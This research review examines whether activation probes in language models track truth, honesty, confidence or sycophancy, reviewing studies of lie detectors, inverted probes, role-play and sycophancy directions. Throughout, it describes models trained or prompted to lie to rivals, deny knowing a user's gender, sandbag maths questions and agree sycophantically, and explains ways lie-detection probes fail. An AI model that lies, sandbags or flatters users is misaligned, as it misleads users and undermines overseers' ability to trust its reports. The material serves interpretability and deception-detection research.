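| Ordinary answer: the model knows that Canberra is Australia's capital and says so | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Honest error: it is convinced that the capital is Sydney and says so | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Confident lie: it knows that the capital is Canberra and says Sydney | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hesitant truth: it leans towards Canberra and says so | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
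| Failed lie: it is convinced that the capital is Sydney and says Canberra to mislead | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Role-play: as an ancient astronomer, it says that the Sun orbits the Earth | No | Depends on whose beliefs count | Depends on whose beliefs count | Probably |

When a model asserts a sentence, it is by definition honest if it represents the sentence as true and dishonest if it represents it as false. Honesty and represented truth can differ for sentences that the model only reads or is asked about. If a user writes that Sydney is the capital of Australia and the model replies "No", the reply is honest even though the model represents the user's sentence as false.

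Many datasets also include only questions that the model can answer correctly. This removes honest errors and failed lies, so truth and honesty match as well. A truth probe will then work as a lie detector, and the data can't show whether it tracks truth or honesty.

### Truth and grammatical polarity

An early case of this problem involved the word "not". Classifiers that learned to separate true from false affirmative sentences often failed on negated ones, such as "Berlin is not the capital of Germany". In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler explained the failure in *Truth is Universal*. In their account, truth affects activations along two directions:

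activation = average for the topic + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here τ is 1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative sentence and −1 for a negated one. t_G is the general truth direction, and t_P is the polarity-sensitive one. The product τp is the truth value of the sentence with any "not" removed. For example, "Berlin is the capital of Germany" and "Berlin is not the capital of Germany" both have τp = 1.

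In affirmative sentences p is always 1, so the difference in means is proportional to t_G + t_P. If we use this direction as a probe on negated sentences, the average score of true sentences minus that of false ones is

2(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = 2(|t_G|² − |t_P|²)

If t_P is longer than t_G, the probe ranks true negated sentences below false ones. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated sentences, the t_P terms cancel and only t_G remains.

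A classifier built on this idea detected lies in realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for logistic regression. *Social Priors* (2026) applied the method to Qwen3-32B and found that t_G perfectly separated true from false statements within both affirmative and negated sentences. On other statements, across 15 models, it typically caught only half of the positives at a 1% false-alarm rate.

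Properties other than negation could also be mixed up with truth. In an online discussion of the paper, Bürger acknowledged that t_G might be a combination of other features. If one of those features changed sign in French text, for example, the probe could fail there too.

### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies a similar problem, with the user's claimed identity in place of polarity. The system prompt states a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the bit, and the model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with one of two letters, whose meanings change on every trial, so a probe can't succeed just by predicting the letter.

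Suppose someone fits a truth probe on ally trials alone, where the model is supposed to be truthful. The true bit and the prescribed answer are the same on every one of these trials, so the two constructs are perfectly aliased. On rival trials, they are always opposite. For any probe fitted on ally trials, therefore,

AUROC for the true bit + AUROC for the prescribed answer = 1 on rival trials

A probe that tracks the prescribed answer will look like a truth probe that has gone into reverse. Jayabahu compared such probes with ones fitted on both kinds of trial. These are the AUROCs for the true bit on new rival trials, at the last layer:

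| Model | Lies to rivals | Probe fitted on ally trials | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for lying to rivals (three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed to lie to rivals | 94% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 80% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 47% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
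| Mistral-7B, rewarded, same answer to every rival | 54% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

A linear probe could still read the bit after training, though someone with only the ally probe might conclude that Gemma had learned to hide or discard the truth. Other researchers have reported deception probes that score below chance after training. Jayabahu argues that a score below chance doesn't show that the information is gone, but doesn't claim that aliasing explains their results.

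The probe fitted on both kinds of trial differs from a sign-flipped ally probe, which would get ally trials wrong. In four of the reward-trained models, its direction had a cosine of 0.53 to 0.59 with the ally probe's direction.

An ally probe can also track different things at different layers. In one Gemma run, the probe still ranked rival trials correctly in the middle layers, but its score fell to 0.354 at layer 26 of 42 and 0.008 at layer 27. The later layers are closer to the output, so their activations may mostly reflect the answer.

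The last two rows of the table suggest that the inverted probes track the answer the model is about to give rather than the one the task prescribes. In these models, the prescribed answer to a rival was still the opposite of the truth, but each model gave every rival the same answer, and the probes didn't invert. Jayabahu did not test this interpretation directly. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports something similar in ordinary conversation. A truth probe, fitted on Qwen2.5-7B's first answer and then frozen, moved with whichever answer the model kept after the user replied.

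Fitting a new probe for every prompt can be misleading too. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B with 14 variants of the instruction to lie. Probes refitted on each variant's ally trials had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on rival trials, while a single frozen probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. On the variant with the largest gap, both probes classified new ally trials perfectly, so no test on compliant data could have distinguished them. On rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986.

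The probes fitted on both kinds of trial had about twice as many examples, so some of their advantage may come from the extra data. The prompt also states the bit, so the probes might be detecting a copy of it from the prompt. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A probe for an instructed Gemma stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000. This is evidence against simple copying, although none of the models in that version lied reliably.

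The experiment also does not show that the models use the direction. Steering the reward-trained Gemma along the better probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

These probes also target the bit rather than honesty. The reward-trained Gemma was honest with nearly every ally and lied to every rival, so an "honesty" probe trained on its answers could succeed by detecting the word "rival".

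### Whose truth does role-play change?

When a model plays a medieval physician, it may generate claims it would otherwise label false. These claims could be lies, or the model might represent them as true while it plays the part.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested this with 15 historical personas. A truth probe was applied to statements in the user's message, so it measured represented truth without asking the model to assert anything. The average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. After fine-tuning on 300 in-character answers per persona, Llama 3.3 70B identified as the character 98% of the time, but the scores of falsehoods the character would have believed rose by only 0.05.

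But the change was selective. For all 15 personas, both fine-tuning and a simple prompt favoured falsehoods the character would have believed over similar ones the character would have rejected.

Other kinds of training raised the probe scores more. A more thorough method of character training raised them by 0.12. Emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model misaligned more generally, raised the scores of falsehoods about historical atrocities by 0.28. When challenged, the models defended their false claims 62% of the time after character training and 56% after emergent misalignment, compared with 14% after the simpler fine-tuning. Character training and emergent misalignment therefore led to similar behavior but quite different probe scores. This comparison is rough because the falsehoods were different. Sturgeon and colleagues also acknowledge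 that their probes may track how likely or coherent a statement is.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied falsehoods that models produced themselves. They collected 8,916 answers from three models, half from the ordinary assistant and half from personas such as a flat-earther or a phrenologist. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the default assistant consistently says, even if the persona would believe it. They chose this definition for safety reasons, since a user who reads a falsehood is misinformed either way.

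In the basic test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe could score perfectly by recognising the prompt. In a stricter test, von Klinski and colleagues put both the true and the false answer after the same persona prompt. They also built three datasets that set truth against a likely confounder:

- In the likelihood test, earlier examples reward wrong answers, so the false answer becomes the more probable one.
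- In the persona-belief test, the prompt describes a character who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13, but doesn't tell the model to say so.
- In the compliance test, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets. The correct answer to 7 + 6 appears as "(13)" and the wrong one as "[11]".

The table shows AUROCs in Llama 3.3 70B for six existing kinds of probe and a new one:

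| What the probe was trained on | Own prompt | Same persona prompt | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts as plain text | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| True and false facts as chat replies | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Characters with a motive to lie or not | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
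| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| New probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions lost almost half of its score when the prompts became the same. Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the label "the prompt told the model to lie" agrees with the label "the model lied". If the model lies at rate h under the honest instruction and at rate d under the dishonest one, then

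agreement = ½[(1 − h) + d]

With five wordings of the instructions, Gemma-2-9B had h = 0.12 and d = 0.85, so the labels for lying and for being told to lie agreed 86% of the time. In a model that obeyed perfectly, the labels would always agree, so they could not distinguish lying from being told to lie.

The new probe is trained on simple facts in affirmative and negated form, and on questions with a system prompt that calls for the wrong answer. On those questions, the true answer is improbable and goes against the system prompt. The probe's perfect scores on the confounder tests are therefore not very surprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. Its score of 0.98 on personas is better evidence, because its training data contained no personas.

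All six earlier probes in the table did worse than chance on the compliance test, which suggests that they respond strongly to obedience. But this doesn't fully explain their failures with personas. The probe with the worst compliance score, 0.03, scored 0.90 when both answers came after the persona prompt, even though the true answer disobeys that prompt too. Models may represent obeying a formatting rule and staying in character differently. In Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.17 on personas, so other confounders probably remain.

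It is also unclear whether the new probe tracks honesty or truth. Von Klinski and colleagues dropped every question that the default assistant got wrong, so the true answer was always the one the assistant would have given. Testing the probe on honest errors would distinguish the two, because only a probe that tracks truth should flag them.

Ying and colleagues built data in which honesty and truth have opposite labels. They told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so that the user expects falsehoods and a true statement counts as a lie. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary facts. A probe trained on all their datasets did well on both kinds of data, which requires scoring a true statement as honest in one context and dishonest in another, so it can't be tracking truth alone.

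### Lies by models with verified beliefs

A lie detector can fail because the detector is bad or because the model wasn't lying. If fine-tuning teaches a model to say that the sky is green, the model may now represent this as true, or it may have learned to say it automatically. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) surveyed seven families of models trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

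Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 models from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. Some, for example, believe the user is female but deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately do badly on maths questions in English. The models state the hidden belief in their written reasoning, and the researchers discarded any reply whose reasoning did not state it.

Another test used unfamiliar tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending depends on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on their belief 60% of the time when built on Qwen 3.5 and 78% of the time when built on Qwen 3.6.

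The "Did you lie?" probe works by asking the model whether its last message was a lie and reading the activation at its yes or no. In training, the model had been honest, had lied and confessed, or had lied and denied it, so the word "yes" or "no" alone doesn't give the label away. Cooney and colleagues compared it with a probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions and with a classifier that uses the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. These are the medians:

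| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Honest and dishonest instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The "Did you lie?" probe and the instruction-trained probe have the same AUROC on trained lies, but the "Did you lie?" probe has clearly higher balanced accuracy. This difference probably comes from the thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues set on ordinary conversations. The instruction-trained probe still ranks many lies above honest answers, but its threshold is in the wrong place.

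The detectors also seem to fail for different reasons. When a prompt, rather than training, made the model hide the user's gender, the "Did you lie?" probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, while the other two were near chance. Fine-tuning may have weakened the signal the first probe uses, whereas the others missed this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The lie, "I don't know your gender", is a false claim about the model itself, so a probe for facts about the world might easily miss it.

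A language model that read the written reasoning detected lies best, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. But this comparison is partly circular, because Cooney and colleagues had kept only the lies that were visible in the reasoning, and checking that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection. They conclude that current detectors can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

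### Belief and commitment

In a confident lie, a model presents an answer as certain while assigning a very low probability to its being correct. Asad and colleagues measured these two kinds of confidence by asking models to rate each answer twice, on a scale from 0.05 to 0.95. One rating, reported belief, is how likely the answer is to be correct. The other, commitment, is how firmly the model could defend the answer if challenged.

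When a prompt asked for a false answer, the models' average reported belief in deceptive answers was between 0.05 and 0.12, close enough to the bottom of the scale to indicate that they rated the answers as false rather than uncertain. Average commitment was higher, at 0.21 to 0.52. When the prompt also told the models to report the highest confidence they could justify, commitment rose to between 0.59 and 0.85, while belief changed by at most 0.035.

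The same gap appeared when the models weren't asked to say anything false. In two models tested on two benchmarks that put them under pressure, commitment was higher than belief for deceptive answers and lower than belief for other answers, in all eight comparisons for each type of answer. Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on unethical choices raised its commitment to deceptive answers by about 0.1 but hardly changed its belief in them.

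Asad and colleagues showed the models their answers again in a new conversation, without the original instructions. Reported belief was 0.16 to 0.56 for deceptive answers that nobody had requested and 0.77 to 0.81 for the others, so the prompt alone doesn't explain the low belief.

A single confidence score would mix belief and commitment, which matter to different people. In 78% of comparisons, human readers said they would be more likely to follow the deceptive answer with the higher commitment. Belief is more useful for a monitor. Low belief identified the deceptive one of two Qwen answers 86 to 88% of the time, compared with 72 to 73% for low commitment.

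These findings concern what models report, and Asad and colleagues don't claim to have verified internal beliefs. A model that sees its own answer can judge it false without having represented it as false while writing it. In a supplementary test, probes on Qwen's activations could detect whether it recognised an answer as deceptive, but there was no evidence that this signal was active during generation.

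### Several kinds of confidence

The confidence a model reports also depends on how one asks for it. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small Qwen models for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five verbal labels, and for a choice between answering and passing. The rank correlations between the three measures were only −0.07 to 0.25.

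In the third format, a correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2 and a pass scored 0. If the model is right with probability p, its expected score for answering is p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, so it should answer whenever p is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. By Campbell and Fiske's standards, stated confidence doesn't even have convergent validity in these models.

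The closest comparison of directions is between stated confidence and accuracy. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) trained one probe to predict how often Qwen2.5-7B would answer a question correctly and another to predict the confidence it would state. The cosine between the probes was below 0.04 at every layer, and Miao and Ungar conclude that the model probably keeps accuracy and stated confidence in separate subspaces. But the probes came from different prompts. They are also filters, which can be nearly perpendicular even when they track the same thing.

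The cosine between the difference-in-means directions for accuracy and confidence depended on the task. It was as high as 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, and as low as −0.63 when the model solved the problem and rated its confidence in the same reply. Miao and Ungar interpret this as reasoning interfering with the model's confidence.

Partial aliasing could also explain it. By the earlier formula, 2r/(1 + r²), two perpendicular and equally strong signals would give a cosine of −0.63 if their labels correlated at about −0.35, and 0.26 if they correlated at 0.13. The model's representations might then be the same in both conditions, and only the relationship between its accuracy and its stated confidence would differ.

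Confidence directions, too, may track more than confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that the one in Olmo 3 32B corresponds to words such as "flawless" at one end and "questionable" at the other. These words describe a claim's quality as much as anyone's certainty about it.

No published study seems to have compared an honesty direction with a confidence direction. The experiments on steering towards "I don't know" didn't measure lying, and the drop in TruthfulQA scores after removing refusal concerns refusal and truthfulness. A direct comparison would need the crossed design described earlier, with dishonesty and uncertainty varied independently and both directions taken from the same layer and token. Steering could then test for a double dissociation, in which the honesty direction changes how often the model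 lies but not how often it abstains, and the confidence direction does the reverse.

Answers that are both dishonest and unsure would be the hardest to collect. If a model gives Canberra and Sydney equal odds of being Australia's capital, neither answer contradicts what it believes. It can still lie by presenting its guess as certain, but that is a lie about its confidence, so even an ideal dataset would not fully separate honesty from confidence.

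## Is sycophancy one construct or several?

Researchers call a model sycophantic when it agrees with users or flatters them more than it should. It might agree that 18 − 12 = 5, adopt a user's opinion of modern art or call a mediocre poem brilliant. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 70 papers, of which 44 covered open agreement with a checkable error, 30 covered open agreement with an opinion and 12 covered praise of the user's abilities or character. Some papers covered more than one of these. Results can depend on the definition used. Gemini ranks as the most sycophantic model tested on a benchmark of whether models give in to factual rebuttals, but as the least sycophantic on one based on personal advice.

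### Agreement and praise

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, tested whether a model represents several such behaviours separately. In their examples, a professor states a belief and asks what the model believes. They distinguish three behaviours:

- **Sycophantic agreement:** the professor says that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees.
- **Genuine agreement:** the professor says that 18 − 12 = 6, and the model agrees.
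- **Sycophantic praise:** the model calls the question "truly insightful", for example, whether or not it agrees.

They used nine datasets, including some on arithmetic and on facts about cities and companies. To avoid mistaking ignorance for sycophancy, they kept only questions the model could answer correctly and consistently. They then computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour at the token that ends the reply.

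In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the two agreement directions was about 0.99 in the early layers. It fell to 0.07 at layer 25 and partly recovered after layer 35. The praise direction's cosine with each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout.

Steering gave similar results. Adding the sycophantic agreement direction made the model agree with false claims, subtracting the genuine agreement direction made it stop agreeing with true ones, and adding the praise direction made it more flattering. The other two behaviours hardly changed in each case. Vennemeyer and colleagues summarise this with a selectivity ratio, which they compute at each layer and then average:

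selectivity = change in the target behaviour / largest change in another behaviour

| Steering direction | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 23.1 | 26.3 | 6.8 |
| Genuine agreement | 17.2 | 6.7 | 8.0 |
| Sycophantic praise | 22.4 | 11.5 | 36.8 |

Averaging selectivity ratios across layers can mislead because layers with tiny cross-effects dominate the average. Suppose the target behaviour changes by 40 points and another behaviour by 0.5 at one layer, while at each of nine other layers they change by 10 and 5 points. The average selectivity is 9.8, although the target's total change is only 2.9 times the other behaviour's.

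Vennemeyer and colleagues also projected each behaviour's directions out of the activations and checked whether the original directions could still detect the behaviours. In the later layers, detection fell to about chance only for the behaviour whose directions they had removed. But that fall is close to guaranteed, because removing a direction sets its score to zero, and the continued detection of the other behaviours mostly follows from the low cosines. The more informative result is that steering still worked after they removed the other two behaviours' components from the steering direction.

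### Agreeing with a false claim means giving a false answer

Sycophantic and genuine agreement differ by construction in whether the user's claim is true, so they also differ in whether the model's answer is true:

| | The model agrees | The model disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| The user's claim is true | Genuine agreement, true answer | False answer |
| The user's claim is false | Sycophantic agreement, false answer | True answer |

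Suppose the model has no representation of sycophancy at all. Its activations contain a when it agrees and −a when it disagrees, plus t when its answer is true and −t when it is false, where a and t are perpendicular. If the four combinations are equally common, comparing each kind of agreement with all the other examples gives

sycophantic agreement direction ∝ a − t

genuine agreement direction ∝ a + t

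cosine = (|a|² − |t|²) / (|a|² + |t|²)

t is 7% as long as a when the cosine is 0.99, and 93% as long when the cosine is 0.07. The fall in cosine between the early and middle layers could therefore just mean that the model has begun to represent whether the answer is true. The same arithmetic explained why truth probes failed on negated sentences.

Agreement and truth together are enough to explain the results, but falsity alone is not. When Vennemeyer and colleagues classified replies in the late layers, they never confused sycophantic agreement with disagreement, even though half of the disagreements were apparently false too. (They number these layers 65 to 80 of Qwen3-30B, which has only 48, so the figures may come from another model.)

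Two general tendencies can also explain the steering. Let A be the model's tendency to agree and T its tendency to answer truthfully, with directions a and t. Agreeing with a false claim depends on A − T, because the two tendencies conflict, while agreeing with a true claim depends on A + T. Steering along a − t raises A and lowers T. If the two changes are equal in size, the model agrees more with false claims and exactly as much with true ones. Steering could therefore be perfectly selective without any mechanism specific to sycophancy.

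An even simpler explanation is possible because of the starting rates. The filter kept questions that the model answers correctly, so without steering it agreed with almost no false claims and almost all true ones. As half of the claims were true, sycophantic agreement started near 0% and genuine agreement near 50%, its maximum. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore pushed sycophantic agreement only up and genuine agreement only down. A single tendency to agree with everything would behave like this:

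| Tendency to agree | Sycophantic agreement | Genuine agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered | Stays near 0% | Falls |
| Unchanged | Near 0% | Near 50% |
| Raised | Rises | Stays near 50% |

Neither rate ever falls as the tendency rises, so state-trace analysis can't rule out a single variable.

A test on 2,451 TruthfulQA prompts avoids part of this problem, because Qwen3-30B already agreed with false claims on 49.8% of them. Steering against sycophantic agreement lowered that rate by 4.5 points and genuine agreement by 0.2, a ratio of over 20. But genuine agreement started at only about 6%. As shares of their starting rates, the two fell by about 9% and 3%, a ratio closer to 3. The 0.2-point drop also represents only about five prompts.

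The evidence that praise is distinct from sycophantic agreement is much stronger. Praise occurred with both true and false answers, so it isn't confounded with falsity. The praise direction also didn't raise sycophantic agreement, even though the starting rates left room for an increase. However, Vennemeyer and colleagues measured praise by having the model complete "you are" with an adjective, and their data contain no deserved praise. The direction may therefore track favourable descriptions in general rather than flattery.

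### The same falsehood from someone else

To test whether the sycophantic agreement direction tracks deference to the user, one could attribute the same false claim (e.g. "18 − 12 = 5") to another source, such as a textbook, and score replies in which the model repeats it. If these replies score as high on the direction as agreement with the user does, the direction tracks repetition of a falsehood, regardless of who made it. If replies score high only when the claim is the user's, the direction tracks something closer to sycophancy.

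Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran the behavioural version of this experiment on four frontier models. They added a claim supporting a wrong option to multiple-choice questions that the models had answered correctly. The models followed the claim somewhat more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, but far more often when it came from an apparently credible source. Changing whether the user or only a private grader would see the answer made little difference, so the models don't seem to have been agreeing just to please their audience.

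Shapira and colleagues conclude that factual sycophancy is mostly a failure of in-context updating, the generally useful process of revising an answer given new information. When they removed a small set of weights that supported sycophancy in open models, performance on standard benchmarks stayed largely intact, but the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

This is compatible with the finding that one can suppress sycophantic agreement without affecting genuine agreement. After the filter, genuine agreement includes only answers that the model would have given anyway, so preserving it doesn't show that the model can still learn from a user who is right when the model is wrong. Shapira and colleagues included such cases, and models that followed users less also tended to follow credible sources less. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the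 time and a credible source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Claude Sonnet 5.

The confusion of sycophancy with falsity also affects probes meant for monitoring. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reuses the data from Vennemeyer and colleagues and labels a reply sycophantic if it agrees with a false claim and candid if it states the truth. Genuine agreements make up 29% of the candid replies, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement alone, but it can succeed by detecting falsehood. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) compares agreement with false claims to agreement with true ones, so a probe could succeed there in the same way.

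If sycophancy probes detect only falsehood, truth probes should also detect sycophancy. The evidence is mixed. Ying and colleagues gave Llama-3.3-70B questions from users who claimed scientific expertise and stated an answer. Probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood didn't generalise to the model's sycophantic lies.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) found more overlap, with cosines of 0.43 to 0.81 between directions for sycophancy and factual lying. But its sycophancy direction contrasts prompts in which the user is wrong with prompts in which the user is right. The lying direction also contrasts false claims with true ones, so some overlap is unsurprising.

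Pandey silenced the attention heads involved in both tasks in Gemma-2-2B. Sycophancy rose from 28% to 81%, while accuracy at judging isolated statements went from 69% to 70%. These heads seem to help the model resist a user's false claim, but it can judge isolated statements without them.

### Do facts transfer to opinions?

A model can agree with a user's opinion without stating anything false, so opinions offer another way to separate sycophancy from falsity. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026, *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*) tested transfer between sycophancy about facts and sycophancy about opinions by extracting a direction from one and testing it on the other. In their conversations, the model first corrects a false claim or disagrees with an opinion. The user then objects, and the model either gives in or holds its position.

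Each cell below gives the result for the subtype's own direction, then the result for the other subtype's direction. Probe scores are AUROCs, and steering effects are the largest changes in the sycophancy rate, in percentage points.

| Test | Gemma-3-12B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting factual sycophancy | 0.98, 0.87 | 0.91, 0.70 |
| Detecting opinion sycophancy | 0.93, 0.91 | 0.92, 0.61 |
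| Steering factual sycophancy | 68, 64 | 22, 11 |
| Steering opinion sycophancy | 80, 82 | 59, 19 |

The steering vectors for the two subtypes had a cosine similarity of 0.84 in Gemma and −0.11 in Llama. Baez and colleagues conclude that Gemma represents the subtypes in much the same way and Llama represents them more separately.

Successful transfer shows that a direction captures something the two subtypes share, but that may not be sycophancy. In both subtypes, a model that gives in reverses its position, often with a phrase such as "You're right". A classifier given only the text of Gemma's replies had AUROCs of 0.97 and 0.91, almost as high as the probes'. Training that classifier on one subtype and testing it on the other would show how much of the transfer could come from wording.

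Failed transfer is ambiguous as well. How well a probe w separates the classes in the other subtype depends on

separation = (w · m) / √(wᵀSw)

where m and S are that subtype's difference in means and within-class covariance. For Gaussian scores, Llama's AUROC of 0.61 corresponds to a gap of 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 2.0 for an AUROC of 0.92. The gap could shrink because the subtypes have different directions, or because the opinion data vary more along w for some unrelated reason. The weak effect of Llama's factual vector even on factual sycophancy also suggests that it may be a poor estimate, and Baez and colleagues acknowledge that it may reflect spurious features of the data.

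Part of the difference between Gemma and Llama could also come from the choice of layer. Baez and colleagues steered each model at the most effective layer they found, which was layer 18 in Gemma and layer 10 in Llama. In Qwen3-30B, the cosine between the two agreement directions went from 0.99 to 0.07 across layers.

A probe's ability to tell the subtypes apart doesn't show that they are different constructs. In both models, a probe could distinguish factual from opinion sycophancy almost perfectly, even though Gemma's steering vectors for the two were nearly the same. A probe can succeed just because the conversations differ in content.

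*Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) used system prompts to make a Gemma-2 model agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. Probes distinguished the three modes perfectly from layer 14 onward, but they may have detected the prompts rather than the modes. They were still 96.7% accurate without those prompts, when only the situation encouraged each mode, though the situations may also differ in recognisable ways. The modes shared a dominant direction and most of their attention heads, and removing the directions for a mode changed the output by less than 7%. The modes therefore look more like styles of one behaviour than separate constructs.

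### One matrix in ten of eleven models

Other work suggests that sycophancy has a single location. Noël, in *Sycophancy Is Often a Single-Layer Phenomenon*, studied 11 open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and traced sycophancy in ten of them to one weight matrix in a feed-forward layer. Any matrix W can be written as a sum of simple parts:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each part multiplies the input's component along v by σ and outputs the result along u. The dominant parts are those with the largest σ. Noël weakened or strengthened the dominant part of each model's matrix and measured how often the model chose the user's wrong answer in a forced choice.

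Noël reports in *Belief Without Justification* that weakening it reduced sycophancy by 31 to 77 percentage points, and strengthening it increased sycophancy on neutral prompts by 18 points. The intervention failed only on Mistral-7B, where compliance was spread over many parts of the matrix.

This result conflicts less with the other findings than it seems to. Noël measured agreement with factual errors, so the result doesn't show that praise or agreement with opinions depends on the same matrix. Even if they did, one matrix can write many directions, so several constructs could depend on it. The dominant part is also the part the matrix amplifies most, so it may affect much more than sycophancy. Noël found that weakening it too far damaged other capabilities. Showing that the matrix is specific to sycophancy would require checking whether the same edit also makes models ignore correct users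 and reliable sources.

The results of Pandey and of Baez and colleagues appear to conflict most sharply, but the two studies used different comparisons to find the direction for factual sycophancy. Pandey compared false claims with true ones, while Baez and colleagues compared giving in to a false claim with rejecting it. For opinion agreement, both compared agreeing with not agreeing. Pandey found that the two directions were nearly perpendicular in every model tested, with cosines below 0.14 in absolute value, while Baez and colleagues found a cosine of 0.84 in Gemma.

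In terms of the agreement signal a and the truth signal t, Pandey's factual direction is −t, the one from Baez and colleagues is a − t, and both opinion directions are a. The expected cosines are then

Pandey: 0

Baez and colleagues: |a| / √(|a|² + |t|²)

The second expression equals 0.84 if t is about 65% as long as a. So the same two signals, neither of which is specific to sycophancy, could produce both results. But they can't produce the cosine of −0.11 in Llama, because the second expression is never negative. Either Llama represents agreement with facts and agreement with opinions differently, or something else in the conversations, such as the wording of the replies, affected the directions.
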